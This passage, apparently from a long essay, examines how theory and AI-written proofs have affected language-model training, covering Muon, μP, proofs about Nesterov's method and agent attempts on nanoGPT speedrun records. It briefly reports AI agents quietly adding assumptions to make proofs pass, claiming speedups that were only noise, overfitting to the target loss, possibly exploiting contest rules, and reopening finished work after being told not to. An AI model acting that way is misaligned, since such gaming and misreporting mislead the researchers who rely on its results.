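Later theory has had similar results. A worst-case analysis suggests that errors in the Newton–Schulz steps could slow Muon down a lot, but *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) trained models of up to 0.6 billion parameters and found that these errors need not slow it down that much. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) tested its own algorithm on models of up to 1.39 billion parameters. Every Muon variant beat AdamW, but NorMuon with a momentum schedule, already the standard recipe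 for those models, had the lowest loss at each size.

The Chinese company Moonshot also used Muon to train a much larger model, Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Developers normally apply Muon only to the matrices in a network's hidden layers and still use AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the remaining parameters.

At these sizes the main difficulties are stability and speed. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Musec*, report that Muon is prone to sudden jumps in the loss and to weights that keep growing. They attribute this to making all the strengths equal, so their version reduces only the strengths above a threshold. It stayed stable at settings where other versions of Muon broke down, but performed no better than they did when all were well tuned. *Gram Newton-Schulz* rearranges the algebra of the Newton–Schulz steps, which cuts the time spent in the optimiser by up to half for trillion-parameter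 models. Like FalconGEMM's multiplication formulas, this is a modest but direct mathematical contribution to training.

### μP: learning rates that carry over

Every optimiser needs a learning rate, and a bad one can ruin a training run. Trying dozens of rates on a very large model is too expensive. Finding the best rate on a small model and copying it to a large one fails when the networks are set up in the usual way. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) trained simple image classifiers with hidden layers between 256 and 8,192 units wide, and the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across those widths. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

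Greg Yang, Edward Hu and their co-authors, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, solved this problem by asking what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide.

μP builds on the fact that the sum of n random numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, is typically about √n in size. Suppose you want to multiply the sum by a constant c to bring its size to about 1. For 100 numbers the right c is 0.1, and for 10,000 it is 0.01, so reusing the first c on the larger sum would give about 10. But if you write c as α/√n, the right α is 1 in both cases. The learning rates in a network need to be rescaled in a similar way, by a power of the network's width that depends on the layer.

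Take a network with one input x, n hidden units and one output:

```
f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) · x
```

In the usual setup, the u's start at about 1 and the v's at about 1/√n, with random signs, so the sum in brackets starts at about 1. The gradient for each v is proportional to the matching u. One step of gradient descent therefore adds θu₁ to v₁, θu₂ to v₂ and so on, where θ depends on the data. The sum in brackets now includes

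```
θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) ≈ θn
```

Squares are never negative, so they add up without cancelling. At a width of 8,192 this term is 32 times larger than at 256, which makes the output far too large. Cutting the learning rate for the whole network would prevent this, but then the u's would barely change.

μP, short for maximal update parametrisation, treats the layers differently. In this example it starts the v's at about 1/n, divides their learning rate by n and multiplies the learning rate of the u's by n. A step then changes the output by about the same amount at any width. For a language model trained with Adam, μP divides the learning rate of the hidden matrices by the width and leaves that of the input layer alone. If a developer goes from a width of 256 to 4,096, the hidden matrices get a sixteenth of the learning rate.

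Earlier papers in the series had proved that a network set up this way approaches a well-defined limit as its width grows, while one with the usual setup does not. If the trained network's performance at each learning rate approaches a limit, the best learning rate should approach one too, so a developer can find it on a smaller model, as long as that model is wide enough.

### The savings, and where μP stops working

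*Tensor Programs V* tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, then used μP to transfer the best one to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the resulting model reached a lower loss than a well-tuned baseline (1.683 against 1.731). Copying settings from the small model to BERT-large without μP made training diverge.

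The largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Tuning on a model 168 times smaller took 7% as much compute as the main training run. The resulting model beat OpenAI's original of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large, but some of that improvement may have had other causes. The model used a newer way of encoding word positions, which the team mistakenly left out of the baseline it retrained for comparison. The team also switched the model to 32-bit arithmetic because training kept failing in 16-bit, while the baseline stayed at 16-bit. The 7% figure for tuning is reliable, but the comparison can't show how much μP improved the model.

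The theory covers width, but developers usually also make a model deeper, train it for longer and use larger batches. *Tensor Programs V* found by experiment that settings often carry over in these cases too. However, the best starting size for the weights didn't carry over well to deeper networks, and settings transferred across depth in only one of the two common arrangements of a transformer's layers. The method doesn't cover dropout and weight decay, which keep a model from memorising its training data, because the right amount of each also depends on the size of the dataset.

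The limit theorem also doesn't explain why the best learning rate settles at a width of a few hundred while the loss keeps improving well beyond that. *Tensor Programs V* leaves this as an open puzzle. The difference is lucky, because if both settled at the same width, there would be no point in training the larger model.

Experiment can also substitute for a theory of wide networks when choosing learning rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths in small models and fitted a curve through the best ones. Producing such a curve takes more compute than applying a theoretical rule, and the curve isn't guaranteed to hold at larger sizes.

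### Where the gains in language models came from

Adam, Muon and μP are a small sample of training methods. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so a developer in 2023 could match a 2012 model's performance with 1/22,000 of the computation. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain across the whole field. They trained small models, removed or replaced one innovation at a time, and measured how much extra computation it took to reach the same loss.

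Most of the innovations tested gave small gains. Better optimisers gave less than a twofold gain, and common learning-rate schedules performed almost equally well. All the changes tested, including the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network) to transformers, together gave a 7.9-fold gain on small models.

The transformer's advantage grows with scale, though. At one level of loss an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer, and at a lower level it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the total gain like this:

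| Source | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

If equal percentage gains count equally, the top two rows account for 88% of the progress. Neither began as a theorem. Researchers settled on the transformer because it performed well. The second gain came from larger and more careful experiments, which corrected an earlier experimental result that had overstated how much of a computing budget should go to larger models rather than more data.

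The totals are very uncertain. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and changing the measured difference between the two scaling trends by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The study tested no changes in data and ended at 2023, so it doesn't include Muon. The ranking is less uncertain, since the transformer and the better balance still accounted for most of the total in all these checks.

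This accounting also slightly understates theory's contribution. It measures the computation in a well-tuned training run but not the computation used for tuning, which μP reduces. Gundlach and colleagues point out that several innovations with small efficiency gains made training much more stable, which their measure doesn't capture either.

### When a proof is worth having

The critics are right about most of this history. The biggest gains came from experiments. A false theorem about Adam, the field's most popular optimiser, survived because every training run also tested Adam itself. If Adam had been failing badly on language models, the loss would have shown it within days, regardless of the proof. Polar Express came after Jordan's experiments had shown that orthogonal updates were worth computing well.

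μP is the exception because it answered a question that was too expensive to settle by experiment. Nobody could train a 6.7-billion-parameter model 256 times to find its best settings, so it was worth a lot to know in advance how they would change with size. The same need exists elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation can look modest, or even harmful, on a small model and still be a large improvement on a big one, so cheap experiments may lead researchers to discard it. A theory that predicted which gains grow with scale would save more than a better optimiser would.

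An AI that is superb at proofs could plausibly help to develop such a theory, but proving seems not to have been the only bottleneck for μP. The calculation for the small network above needs only undergraduate probability, although extending it to general networks took several papers. Someone first had to suspect that the best learning rate would stabilize at a much smaller width than the loss, and the limit theorem gave no reason to expect that.

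## AI-written proofs about learning algorithms

Since 2025, AI models have been proving theorems about optimisation, the part of machine learning theory closest to training. In the best-known result, Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA and now at OpenAI, used ChatGPT to answer a 42-year-old open question about a method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983.

### What Ryu's theorem says

Nesterov's accelerated gradient method adds momentum to gradient descent. On step k it computes

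```
x_new = y − (1/L) · (gradient at y)
y_new = x_new + k/(k + 3) · (x_new − x_old)
```

The first line is an ordinary gradient step with learning rate 1/L, where L is a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. The second line continues in the direction of the last move, more strongly as k grows. On the problems the theory covers, the gap between the loss and its minimum after k steps is at most proportional to 1/k², compared with 1/k for gradient descent. Taking ten times as many steps therefore reduces the upper bound on the gap about a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

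Theorists knew that the loss approaches its minimum, but not whether the parameters settle at a single point. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with a flat bottom, every point on the bottom has the lowest possible loss, so momentum might keep carrying the parameters from one side to the other forever, even as the loss approaches its minimum. Jang and Ryu (2025) proved in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* that the parameters always approach a single point.

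They first replaced the separate steps with smooth motion, like a ball rolling with friction that weakens over time:

X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0

Here X is the ball's position at time t, f is the loss and f\* is its minimum. For any lowest point z, theorists already knew of a kind of energy that never increases:

E_z = t²(f(X) − f\*) + ½|tX′ + 2(X − z)|²

It can't fall below zero either, so it must approach a limit. Now suppose the ball keeps returning to two different lowest points, a and b. Subtracting E_b from E_a cancels the terms that involve the loss and the squared speed. If D is the squared distance to a minus the squared distance to b, what remains is

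t·D′ + 2D = E_a − E_b

The right side approaches a constant, so D must approach half that constant. But D is close to −|a − b|² whenever the ball is near a, and close to +|a − b|² whenever it is near b. D can therefore approach a single number only if a and b are the same point.

### Twelve hours with ChatGPT

Ryu had spent more than 40 hours on the problem without AI and without success, according to The Decoder. With ChatGPT, he solved it in twelve hours over three evenings. Several other researchers had also missed the idea of subtracting the energies. Most earlier work had relied on an argument that works when the friction is stronger than 3/t but fails at exactly 3/t.

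About 80% of the arguments GPT-5 Pro generated were wrong. Jang and Ryu filtered these out, kept track of what had been established, picked the ideas worth developing and decided when an approach was exhausted. The model supplied the candidate arguments and the final proof. Proving the result for the rolling ball was the hard part. Jang and Ryu are confident they could have adapted that proof to Nesterov's actual steps in a day or two without AI, and three other researchers did so independently after seeing Ryu's post about the rolling-ball proof.

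The human contribution looks smaller in hindsight, because GPT-5 Pro was able to produce a complete proof for the rolling ball from a single prompt. James R. Lee sent the prompt to Jang and Ryu after the announcement, and it worked on their third try. The prompt suggests looking at pairs of possible end points. Jang and Ryu consider this a mild hint, but comparing two end points is a large part of the idea. Choosing to start with the simpler problem also mattered, since GPT-5 and later versions failed when asked to prove the result for Nesterov's steps directly.

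An earlier version of the paper also claimed partial results for weaker friction, but Jang and Ryu later found an error that invalidated them completely. The model had produced the argument, and they had checked it less carefully because it wasn't the main result.

The theorem did not change how anyone trains a model. Nesterov's two-line method is the same as before, and the proof gives no reason to choose a different learning rate or stopping time.

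### A better bound in 17 minutes

On 20 August 2025, two months before Ryu's result, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tried a smaller experiment, described in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). He picked a recent paper about the shape of gradient descent's loss curve. Its first version proved that, for learning rates up to 1/L, each step reduces the loss by no more than the step before, and showed that this can fail above 1.75/L.

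Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro this version and asked for a better bound. After about 17 minutes, the model returned a correct proof for rates up to 1.5/L. The paper's human authors had already proved the full 1.75/L in their second version, using a different argument. Bubeck thought some experts could have produced the model's proof in hours, and most in a few days. OpenAI's internal models could already derive 1.75/L from the question alone when given a few hours.

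Theorists had long known that gradient descent converges on these problems at any learning rate below 2/L. The new bounds describe how smoothly the loss falls but don't give developers any additional learning rates.

### Proving the exact worst case

By 2026 researchers were building proof workflows specifically for optimisation. *Peppy* (Suh, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), released in September, looks for the best possible guarantee for a given method.

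There are infinitely many possible loss functions, but a method that takes N steps depends on the loss at only a handful of points, so a computer can search the possible values and gradients at those points for the worst combination. This gives numbers for one particular N, such as 5. Someone then has to find formulas that fit the numbers and prove them for every N. Experts used to do this by hand, but in Peppy an AI agent does most of it. A symbolic algebra program checks the resulting identities.

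Suh and colleagues first tested Peppy on five methods whose exact guarantees were known, one in two versions. All 30 attempts produced a proof that passed the checks, averaging about 40 to 60 minutes each. Peppy then settled five conjectures, some about a decade old, including three about versions of Nesterov's method. The team gave the agent the conjectured formulas, which people had stated years earlier, and had to edit the longer proofs to make them readable.

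One of the new guarantees covers the version of Nesterov's method above. If the starting point is a distance R from a lowest point, then after N steps the loss is above its minimum by at most

2LR² / ((N + 2)(N + 3))

The standard energy argument gives a bound of 2LR²/(N + 1)². After 100 steps, the new bound is about 3% lower. It can't be improved, because some loss function reaches it exactly. But the method itself is unchanged, so the new bound gives a tighter guarantee without making any training run faster.

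A proof can also come with a new method. In *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026) used similar calculations to design optimisers. A language model found the formulas and proofs, Lean checked the main theorems, and a person approved each stage. One of their methods makes the gradient small as quickly as possible, and its guarantee is better than the previous best by a factor of about 1.35. This is closer to something a developer could use, but the guarantee requires exact gradients and a convex loss.

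Other proofs establish limits on what a method can achieve. Researchers had found that varying the learning rate on a planned schedule can speed up gradient descent without momentum, reducing the gap to the minimum loss after T steps from about 1/T to about 1/T^1.27. Ma and Chen (2026) show in *A lower bound for stepsize-based acceleration of gradient descent* that no such schedule can guarantee better than about 1/T^1.93, which falls short of the 1/T² that momentum achieves. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the proof under their guidance. The result could spare theorists a fruitless search, but it may not affect training in practice, because Adam and Muon already use momentum.

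### Checking proofs that people have already written

ProofLoom deals with stochastic optimisation, in which each gradient comes from a random batch of data, as in real training. Given an algorithm, a theorem about it and a published proof, the system writes the whole argument in Lean without human help. Wang and colleagues used it on 33 algorithms, producing 490,693 lines of Lean. They also tested it on fifteen benchmark tasks, with up to 48 hours allowed for each. Human raters gave its work an average of 6.3 out of 7 for textbook algorithms and 6.4 for research papers. The best of six other systems scored 4.9 and 5.0.

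An AI that is stuck on a proof can make the problem easier by quietly adding an assumption. ProofLoom therefore has a separate agent check every change to the formal statement against the source. In 43 difficult cases, removing this agent raised the number of wrong repairs from one to six.

Several of the algorithms come from deep learning. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The paper that introduced it states a theorem about how well the trained model will do on new data. The theorem assumes that adding random noise of a certain size to the parameters doesn't lower the average loss, but the proof applies this assumption to smaller noise. Wang and colleagues give a loss curve where the assumption holds for the larger noise but fails for the smaller. The loss is 0.4 without noise, and its average is 0.473 with the larger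 noise and 0.382 with the smaller.

Making the right assumption about the smaller noise corrects the theorem without changing SAM's training procedure. Similarly, people kept using Adam after its faulty proof was corrected.

### What learning theorists gained

Theorists have gained from these tools. In Amazon Science's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* (March 2026), the learning theorists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth describe using AI agents to write a 50-page paper in three weeks in summer 2025, work that would normally have taken months. The paper concerns a network of simple linear models that share a dataset but each have access to only some of its features.

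Kearns and Roth knew roughly how the proofs should go. They described in a few sentences a result and why it should be true, and the AI turned this into precise definitions, a theorem and a proof. It also proved a small result that they hadn't known about, which simplified one of their main arguments. They report that in later papers, AI contributed ideas crucial to the results.

About a quarter of the proofs were wrong. That is far less than the 80% that Jang and Ryu threw out, but filling in a known outline is much easier than solving an open problem. An expert who spotted a mistake could often get the AI to fix it, but building on an uncorrected mistake often led to a dead end. The agents also kept proposing to reopen a finished part of the project after being told to leave it alone. When writing code for the experiments, they sometimes produced complicated programs quickly and then got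 stuck for hours on printing a loop counter.

The account shows that AI can speed up research in machine learning theory. It describes no change in how people train large models, and a theorem about linear models that share features was unlikely to lead to one.

### What separates the theorems from deep learning

A tiny network is enough to break the main assumptions. Suppose it multiplies its input by u and then by v, and that for an input of 1 the right output is 1. The squared error is

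loss = (uv − 1)²

Nesterov's guarantee and most of the others above require the loss to be convex, meaning that the loss halfway between two settings is never higher than the average of their losses. Here the loss is 0 at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at u = v = 0, so it is not convex. Real networks have the same problem on a far larger scale, because many different settings of the parameters compute the same function.

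Smoothness is the assumption that some fixed L limits how quickly the gradient changes. In this example, the slope in the u direction changes at a rate of 2v², which is 200 when v is 10 and 20,000 when v is 100. No single L works for all values of v, so the learning rate 1/L in Nesterov's method isn't defined unless the parameters stay within some region.

Theorists have results for non-convex losses, and ProofLoom has formalised some of them. These results usually guarantee only that the gradient will become small. In the tiny network, the gradient is exactly zero at u = v = 0, where the output is completely wrong, so a method could meet that guarantee and still stop there.

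The guarantees are also for the worst case, like the theorem about Adam's failures. Peppy's bounds are exact only for the hardest loss function that fits the assumptions, so a method with a worse guarantee may still be faster on a developer's actual loss function.

Theorems about data rely on similar simplifications. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asked when more data is sure to improve a model's average performance, which matters to anyone paying for a larger dataset. Variants of GPT-5.2 Pro derived every result, and people only prompted the model, verified the proofs and copied them out. But the results are about fitting standard families of distributions, such as the bell curve, to data that comes from the same family, and no one knows of a family that real text comes from.

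### Could cheap proofs make theory predictive?

Theorists have often assumed convexity because it makes proofs manageable. If a proof took an hour of computing instead of months of work, they could try hundreds of more realistic assumptions, work out what each one implies about training, and keep those whose implications turn out to be true. Kearns and Roth hope for something like this when they imagine researchers working at a higher level of abstraction, with more credit for choosing problems and models well and less for technical skill.

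Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a predictive theory is emerging. In a conversation with Kunin published by the AI company Imbue, Kanjun Qiu described the benefit of such a theory as "less guess and check" and more ability to predict how a training run will go. μP already provides this benefit for learning rates.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this hope in *VALG*. They tried VALG, a system of agents for machine learning theory, on nine questions drawn from open problems at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory. When a proof fails, VALG works out whether the fault lies in one step, in the plan of the proof or in the statement itself. It changes the assumptions only if the statement is at fault, and then records how the new theorem relates to the original question. The nine runs produced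 22 theorems. Two runs answered the question as posed, and the other seven produced special cases, results about restricted methods or theorems with extra conditions.

This shows that AI can search through assumptions as well as proofs. But VALG changes an assumption when it can't prove the theorem, so its search favors assumptions that make a theorem provable. A predictive theory needs assumptions that real networks satisfy, and finding those takes measurements. Zhang and colleagues judged the theorems by how much of the original problem they solved, which doesn't test whether they predict a training run. VALG's own AI reviewers checked the proofs, rather than Lean.

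Agents could in principle do the measuring too. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which one agent can work on proofs and run training experiments, in one case for more than 20 hours without intervention. An agent like this could derive a prediction, train a few small networks to test it and discard the assumption if the prediction failed. That would be a much better test of the hope than another solved conjecture. Zimmer and colleagues caution that their checks only partly solve the verification problem, so a researcher still has to review the work rigorously.

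Reviewing could become the bottleneck. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) predicts "proof indigestion", with AI producing proofs faster than people can verify them, write them up or use them. Lean can help with verification, but it can't check whether an assumption is realistic. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, points out that once machines both prove and check theorems, people still have to read each theorem's claims and assumptions. Statisticians often summarize those assumptions as "under the usual regularity conditions", and for deep learning the assumptions are the part most likely to be wrong.

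## Training speed records: where mathematical ability has not yet shown

New theorems have barely changed how people train models, but the AI systems that prove them might speed up AI research in other ways, such as writing better training code. If so, public training speed records should have begun to fall faster. In August 2026 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, looked for a similar acceleration in every public record of discovery it could find.

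### What METR looked for

METR plotted discoveries over time in three fields and looked for changes in slope, taking January 2026 as the date when AI's effects might first become visible. It counted every discovery, including those nobody credited to AI, which makes sense because people don't always report when AI helped them. But METR judged the slopes by eye, and AI agents collected and analysed the data.

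The sharpest rise was in disclosed software vulnerabilities. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring files, disclosed nine in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count went from six to 39 by early August, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit grew much more slowly.

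Mathematics had probably accelerated too, though METR found this harder to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers doesn't measure their value. METR also checked old lists of open problems and found three that AI had helped solve in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later, so METR's conclusion about mathematics now looks too cautious.

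The third field was optimisation, here meaning any improvement in how well a program does a fixed task. METR followed seven series and saw no clear acceleration in any. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and only one of its official changes, which made it 0.6% faster, credits a language model. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13% faster in its 2024 release and 0.6% faster in 2025. The record in the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, has stood since October 2023.

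METR's entry on the exponent of matrix multiplication ends in 2024, before AI showed that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The six improvements after 2010 had lowered the upper bound by 0.0024 in total, and AI has since lowered it by about 50 times as much. This is clearly a break from the old trend, but progress on the exponent comes only from proofs, and the new method is not useful for training a real network.

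### The nanoGPT speedrun

Of METR's seven series, the nanoGPT speedrun most resembles the work of an AI company. Contestants train a small language model on web text using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The public code repository, modded-nanogpt, specifies a model with 124 million active parameters and a target loss of 3.28 on text not used in training. At that loss, the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 27 equally likely tokens. Contestants may change the network, the optimiser and the code that runs on the chips.

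The first 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes. In April 2026, METR (2026) sorted these records by where each idea came from. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Techniques they adapted made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented for the speedrun, including Muon, made it another 1.6 times faster.

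Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the time of every record since January 2025, which gives the size of each gain:

| Record | AI system | What it changed | Seconds before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Coordination between GPUs, and links between layers | 159.4 → 157.5 | 1.2% |
| 60 | Locus | The code that calculates the loss | 106.9 → 105.9 | 0.9% |
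| 69 | Aster | How code on the GPU reads memory | 92.1 → 91.68 | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station | Learning rate late in training, and text length | 90.96 → 89.76 | 1.3% |

The four records that AI agents contributed to cut training time by a combined 3.8%. All contestants together cut it by 44% between record 32 and record 72. The four therefore accounted for a tenth of the records in that period and, if equal percentage gains count equally, about 7% of the speed-up.

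METR rated all four as shallow or moderate in depth, but found them similar to human records from the same period. For one of them, though, Station discovered that the compiled code was silently ignoring one of the settings, which people had missed for months. Nobody has disclosed how closely people directed the agents, how much computing the agents used or how often they failed, so it is hard to learn more from these records.

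By August there were five AI records. The fifth is probably one by the AI company Recursive, listed in June by Backlist (2026), a site that ranks posts. It cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, and this 3% gain would be the largest of the five. Jerry Tworek, an AI researcher whom METR quotes, thought "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead" because so little had come of all the tokens spent on the speedrun.

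### CIFAR-10

AI has done better in a similar contest for image recognition. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Contestants try to train a network to classify 94% of the test images correctly as quickly as possible on a single Nvidia A100.

The latest CIFAR-10 record that the organisers acknowledge belongs to Hiverge's system, which cut the time by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds to roughly two. METR also reports a later claim of 1.828 seconds, which used Claude Fable, but the organisers haven't acknowledged it, and it may exploit the rules rather than improve training. Hiverge's gain is far larger than any AI gain on nanoGPT, but people have made comparable gains on CIFAR-10 before, so METR doesn't count it as a change of pace. With so few records, it would take several more gains of this size to show such a change.

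### What has happened since August

The nanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025. It then fell by 20% in three months, to 2 minutes 20 seconds, largely through improvements that nobody had published elsewhere, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 it had fallen another 39%, to 85.56 seconds, but by June it had fallen only about 10% further. Progress was therefore slower in the months after January 2026, when METR expected AI's effects to appear, than in the months before.

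One contestant then combined at least six changes, including more 8-bit arithmetic and a table with 84.6 million rows of short token sequences, and cut the record from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds. On 28 October Herman Brunborg announced a time of 6.7 seconds, a larger gain in percentage terms than all the previous gains since January 2025 combined.

Small models learn little from text they have seen only a few times, so Brunborg's method gives the model hints about the next token. While the GPUs train the model, the CPUs, which used to sit mostly idle, go through 37 billion tokens of text and build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. If the test text quotes Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, for example, the table may contain the rest of the line. On rare passages like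 this one, the hints reduce the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, which means the model usually gives the right token a probability above 80%. Most of the total gain comes from more common phrases.

This jump should not be credited to AI's mathematical ability. Brunborg describes the idea in the first person and needed no new theorem for it, although AI may well have helped with the code. The gain may also not carry over to larger models. Muon, which changed how a network learns, did carry over to models thousands of times larger. But the hints lower the loss partly by letting the model look up phrases, and a large model trained on trillions of tokens has already seen many of these often enough to learn them.

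A steeper slope therefore isn't good evidence of AI's influence unless its cause is also known. METR's method would have shown Brunborg's record as a dramatic acceleration.

### Why a checkable score is not enough

A program can score every attempt to speed up training, as it can with theorem proving. Lean only has to check a proof once, but training runs start from random parameters, so their results vary slightly and a useless change can look like an improvement.

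Suppose a researcher runs an old method n times and a new one n times. If σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, δ. This requires δ to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so each method needs

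n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ)²

runs. If the gain is as large as the typical spread between runs, n is about 16. If it is half as large, n is about 63, and if it is a quarter as large, about 251.

Testing one idea this way on the speedrun would cost roughly $73. At 85.56 seconds each, 63 runs of each method take about three hours in total, and Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, as paying about $73 for three hours on the same kind of machine. But an agent that tries 650 ideas would need about $23,000 to test them all this carefully, even if it reused the same 63 runs of the old method every time. For a model that costs $1 million to train, 63 runs of each method would cost $126 million, so developers of large models have to experiment on small ones.

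Trying many ideas makes the problem worse. If an agent runs the same code 100 times and keeps the best score, that score is typically about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, even though the code hasn't changed. To guard against this, an OpenAI training contest accepts a record only if it lowers the loss by at least 0.005, with enough repeated runs to make a fluke less than 1% likely, according to its guide to *record submissions*.

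A real speed gain can still be useless to anyone training a different model. Karpathy's nanochat project, a small ChatGPT-style model with its own speed contest, rejects changes that work at only one model size, because it aims to train a whole series of models. Theorems don't have this problem, because a theorem holds wherever its assumptions do.

### What automated experiment loops find

In an automated experiment loop, an AI agent changes the training code, runs an experiment, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries again. These loops offer better evidence than the public records because the people running them know how much they spent and can count the failures.

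In July, METR (2026) had agents work on the speedrun starting from record 78, with up to $10,000 and five days for each attempt. It gave the agents 32 GPUs and told them to confirm any promising change with eight training runs. By the formula above, eight runs per method reliably detect only gains of at least 1.4 standard deviations. METR then ran every claimed improvement at least 40 more times.

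The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had reported speedups that were only noise and disappeared in these tests. The best of the newer models, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. METR estimates from interviews that a human contestant needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of labour, for each 1% gain. By that estimate, Opus 4.8 is cheaper than a person for the first $3,300 of spending and more expensive after that. This crossover depends heavily on the estimate of human cost, which is rough. If a 1% gain cost $1,000 in human labour, the crossover would come at $120.

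METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes were worth keeping, and the maintainer would have accepted those behind roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The best idea was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timings in its own logs. Other changes overfitted to the target, such as stopping as soon as the loss first reached 3.28. GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants, and the maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

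The AI company Prime Intellect ran a larger search on another track of the speedrun, where contestants try to reach the target in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimiser and a few related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

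The record was real, but it relied on human work. The agents were good at combining and tuning published methods, and they depended on people's new submissions to keep improving. When Prime Intellect ran one session in which every idea had to be new, the agents proposed many ideas and none worked. They also didn't always adjust a new optimiser's learning rate before judging it, so they may have abandoned good ideas. They kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. Removing some of these and retuning the rest saved about 20 steps.

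By August people had lowered the human record to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 newer and older models on the same task, starting from a baseline of 3,290. A selection:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
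| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record, a much better result than that of METR's agents on the main track. This is also evidence of rapid progress, since GPT-5.5 closed only 8%, although it stopped after about a day. But mathematical strength doesn't predict very well how models rank on this task. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad in the simple Lean loop h1, but closed only 36% of the gap here. A proper comparison of the two skills would require testing the same models on both with equal budgets.

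Other evidence supports optimism. METR credits Karpathy's autoresearch, a loop of the same kind, with speeding up nanochat, where gains have to hold at several model sizes. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new best results on all five optimisation problems they tried. They used a simple model and spent very little. METR calls it "somewhat of a puzzle" that such methods haven't sped up progress in general.

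METR suggests a possible answer by comparing AI research to picking apples when agents can reach only some of the branches. The first agent on a problem quickly finds the improvements within its reach, leaving little for a second agent, however much it spends. On this view, an agent could set a record on every new problem it tried without raising the long-run pace of progress on any of them. Easy gains are hard to find in the speedrun because contestants have been working on it since 2024 and AI had already contributed to the code METR's agents started from. Better models may find harder improvements, as Fable 5 seems to have done.

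### Money, secrecy, restrictions and bad data

Perhaps people have simply spent less on training speed. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, while METR estimates that all human work on the speedrun up to April was worth about $250,000. More money would probably buy more records. But in METR's tests, the newer agents' gains grew only logarithmically with spending, with each doubling of the budget bringing about the same improvement. At that rate, spending a hundred times more would bring less than seven times the improvement from a single doubling.

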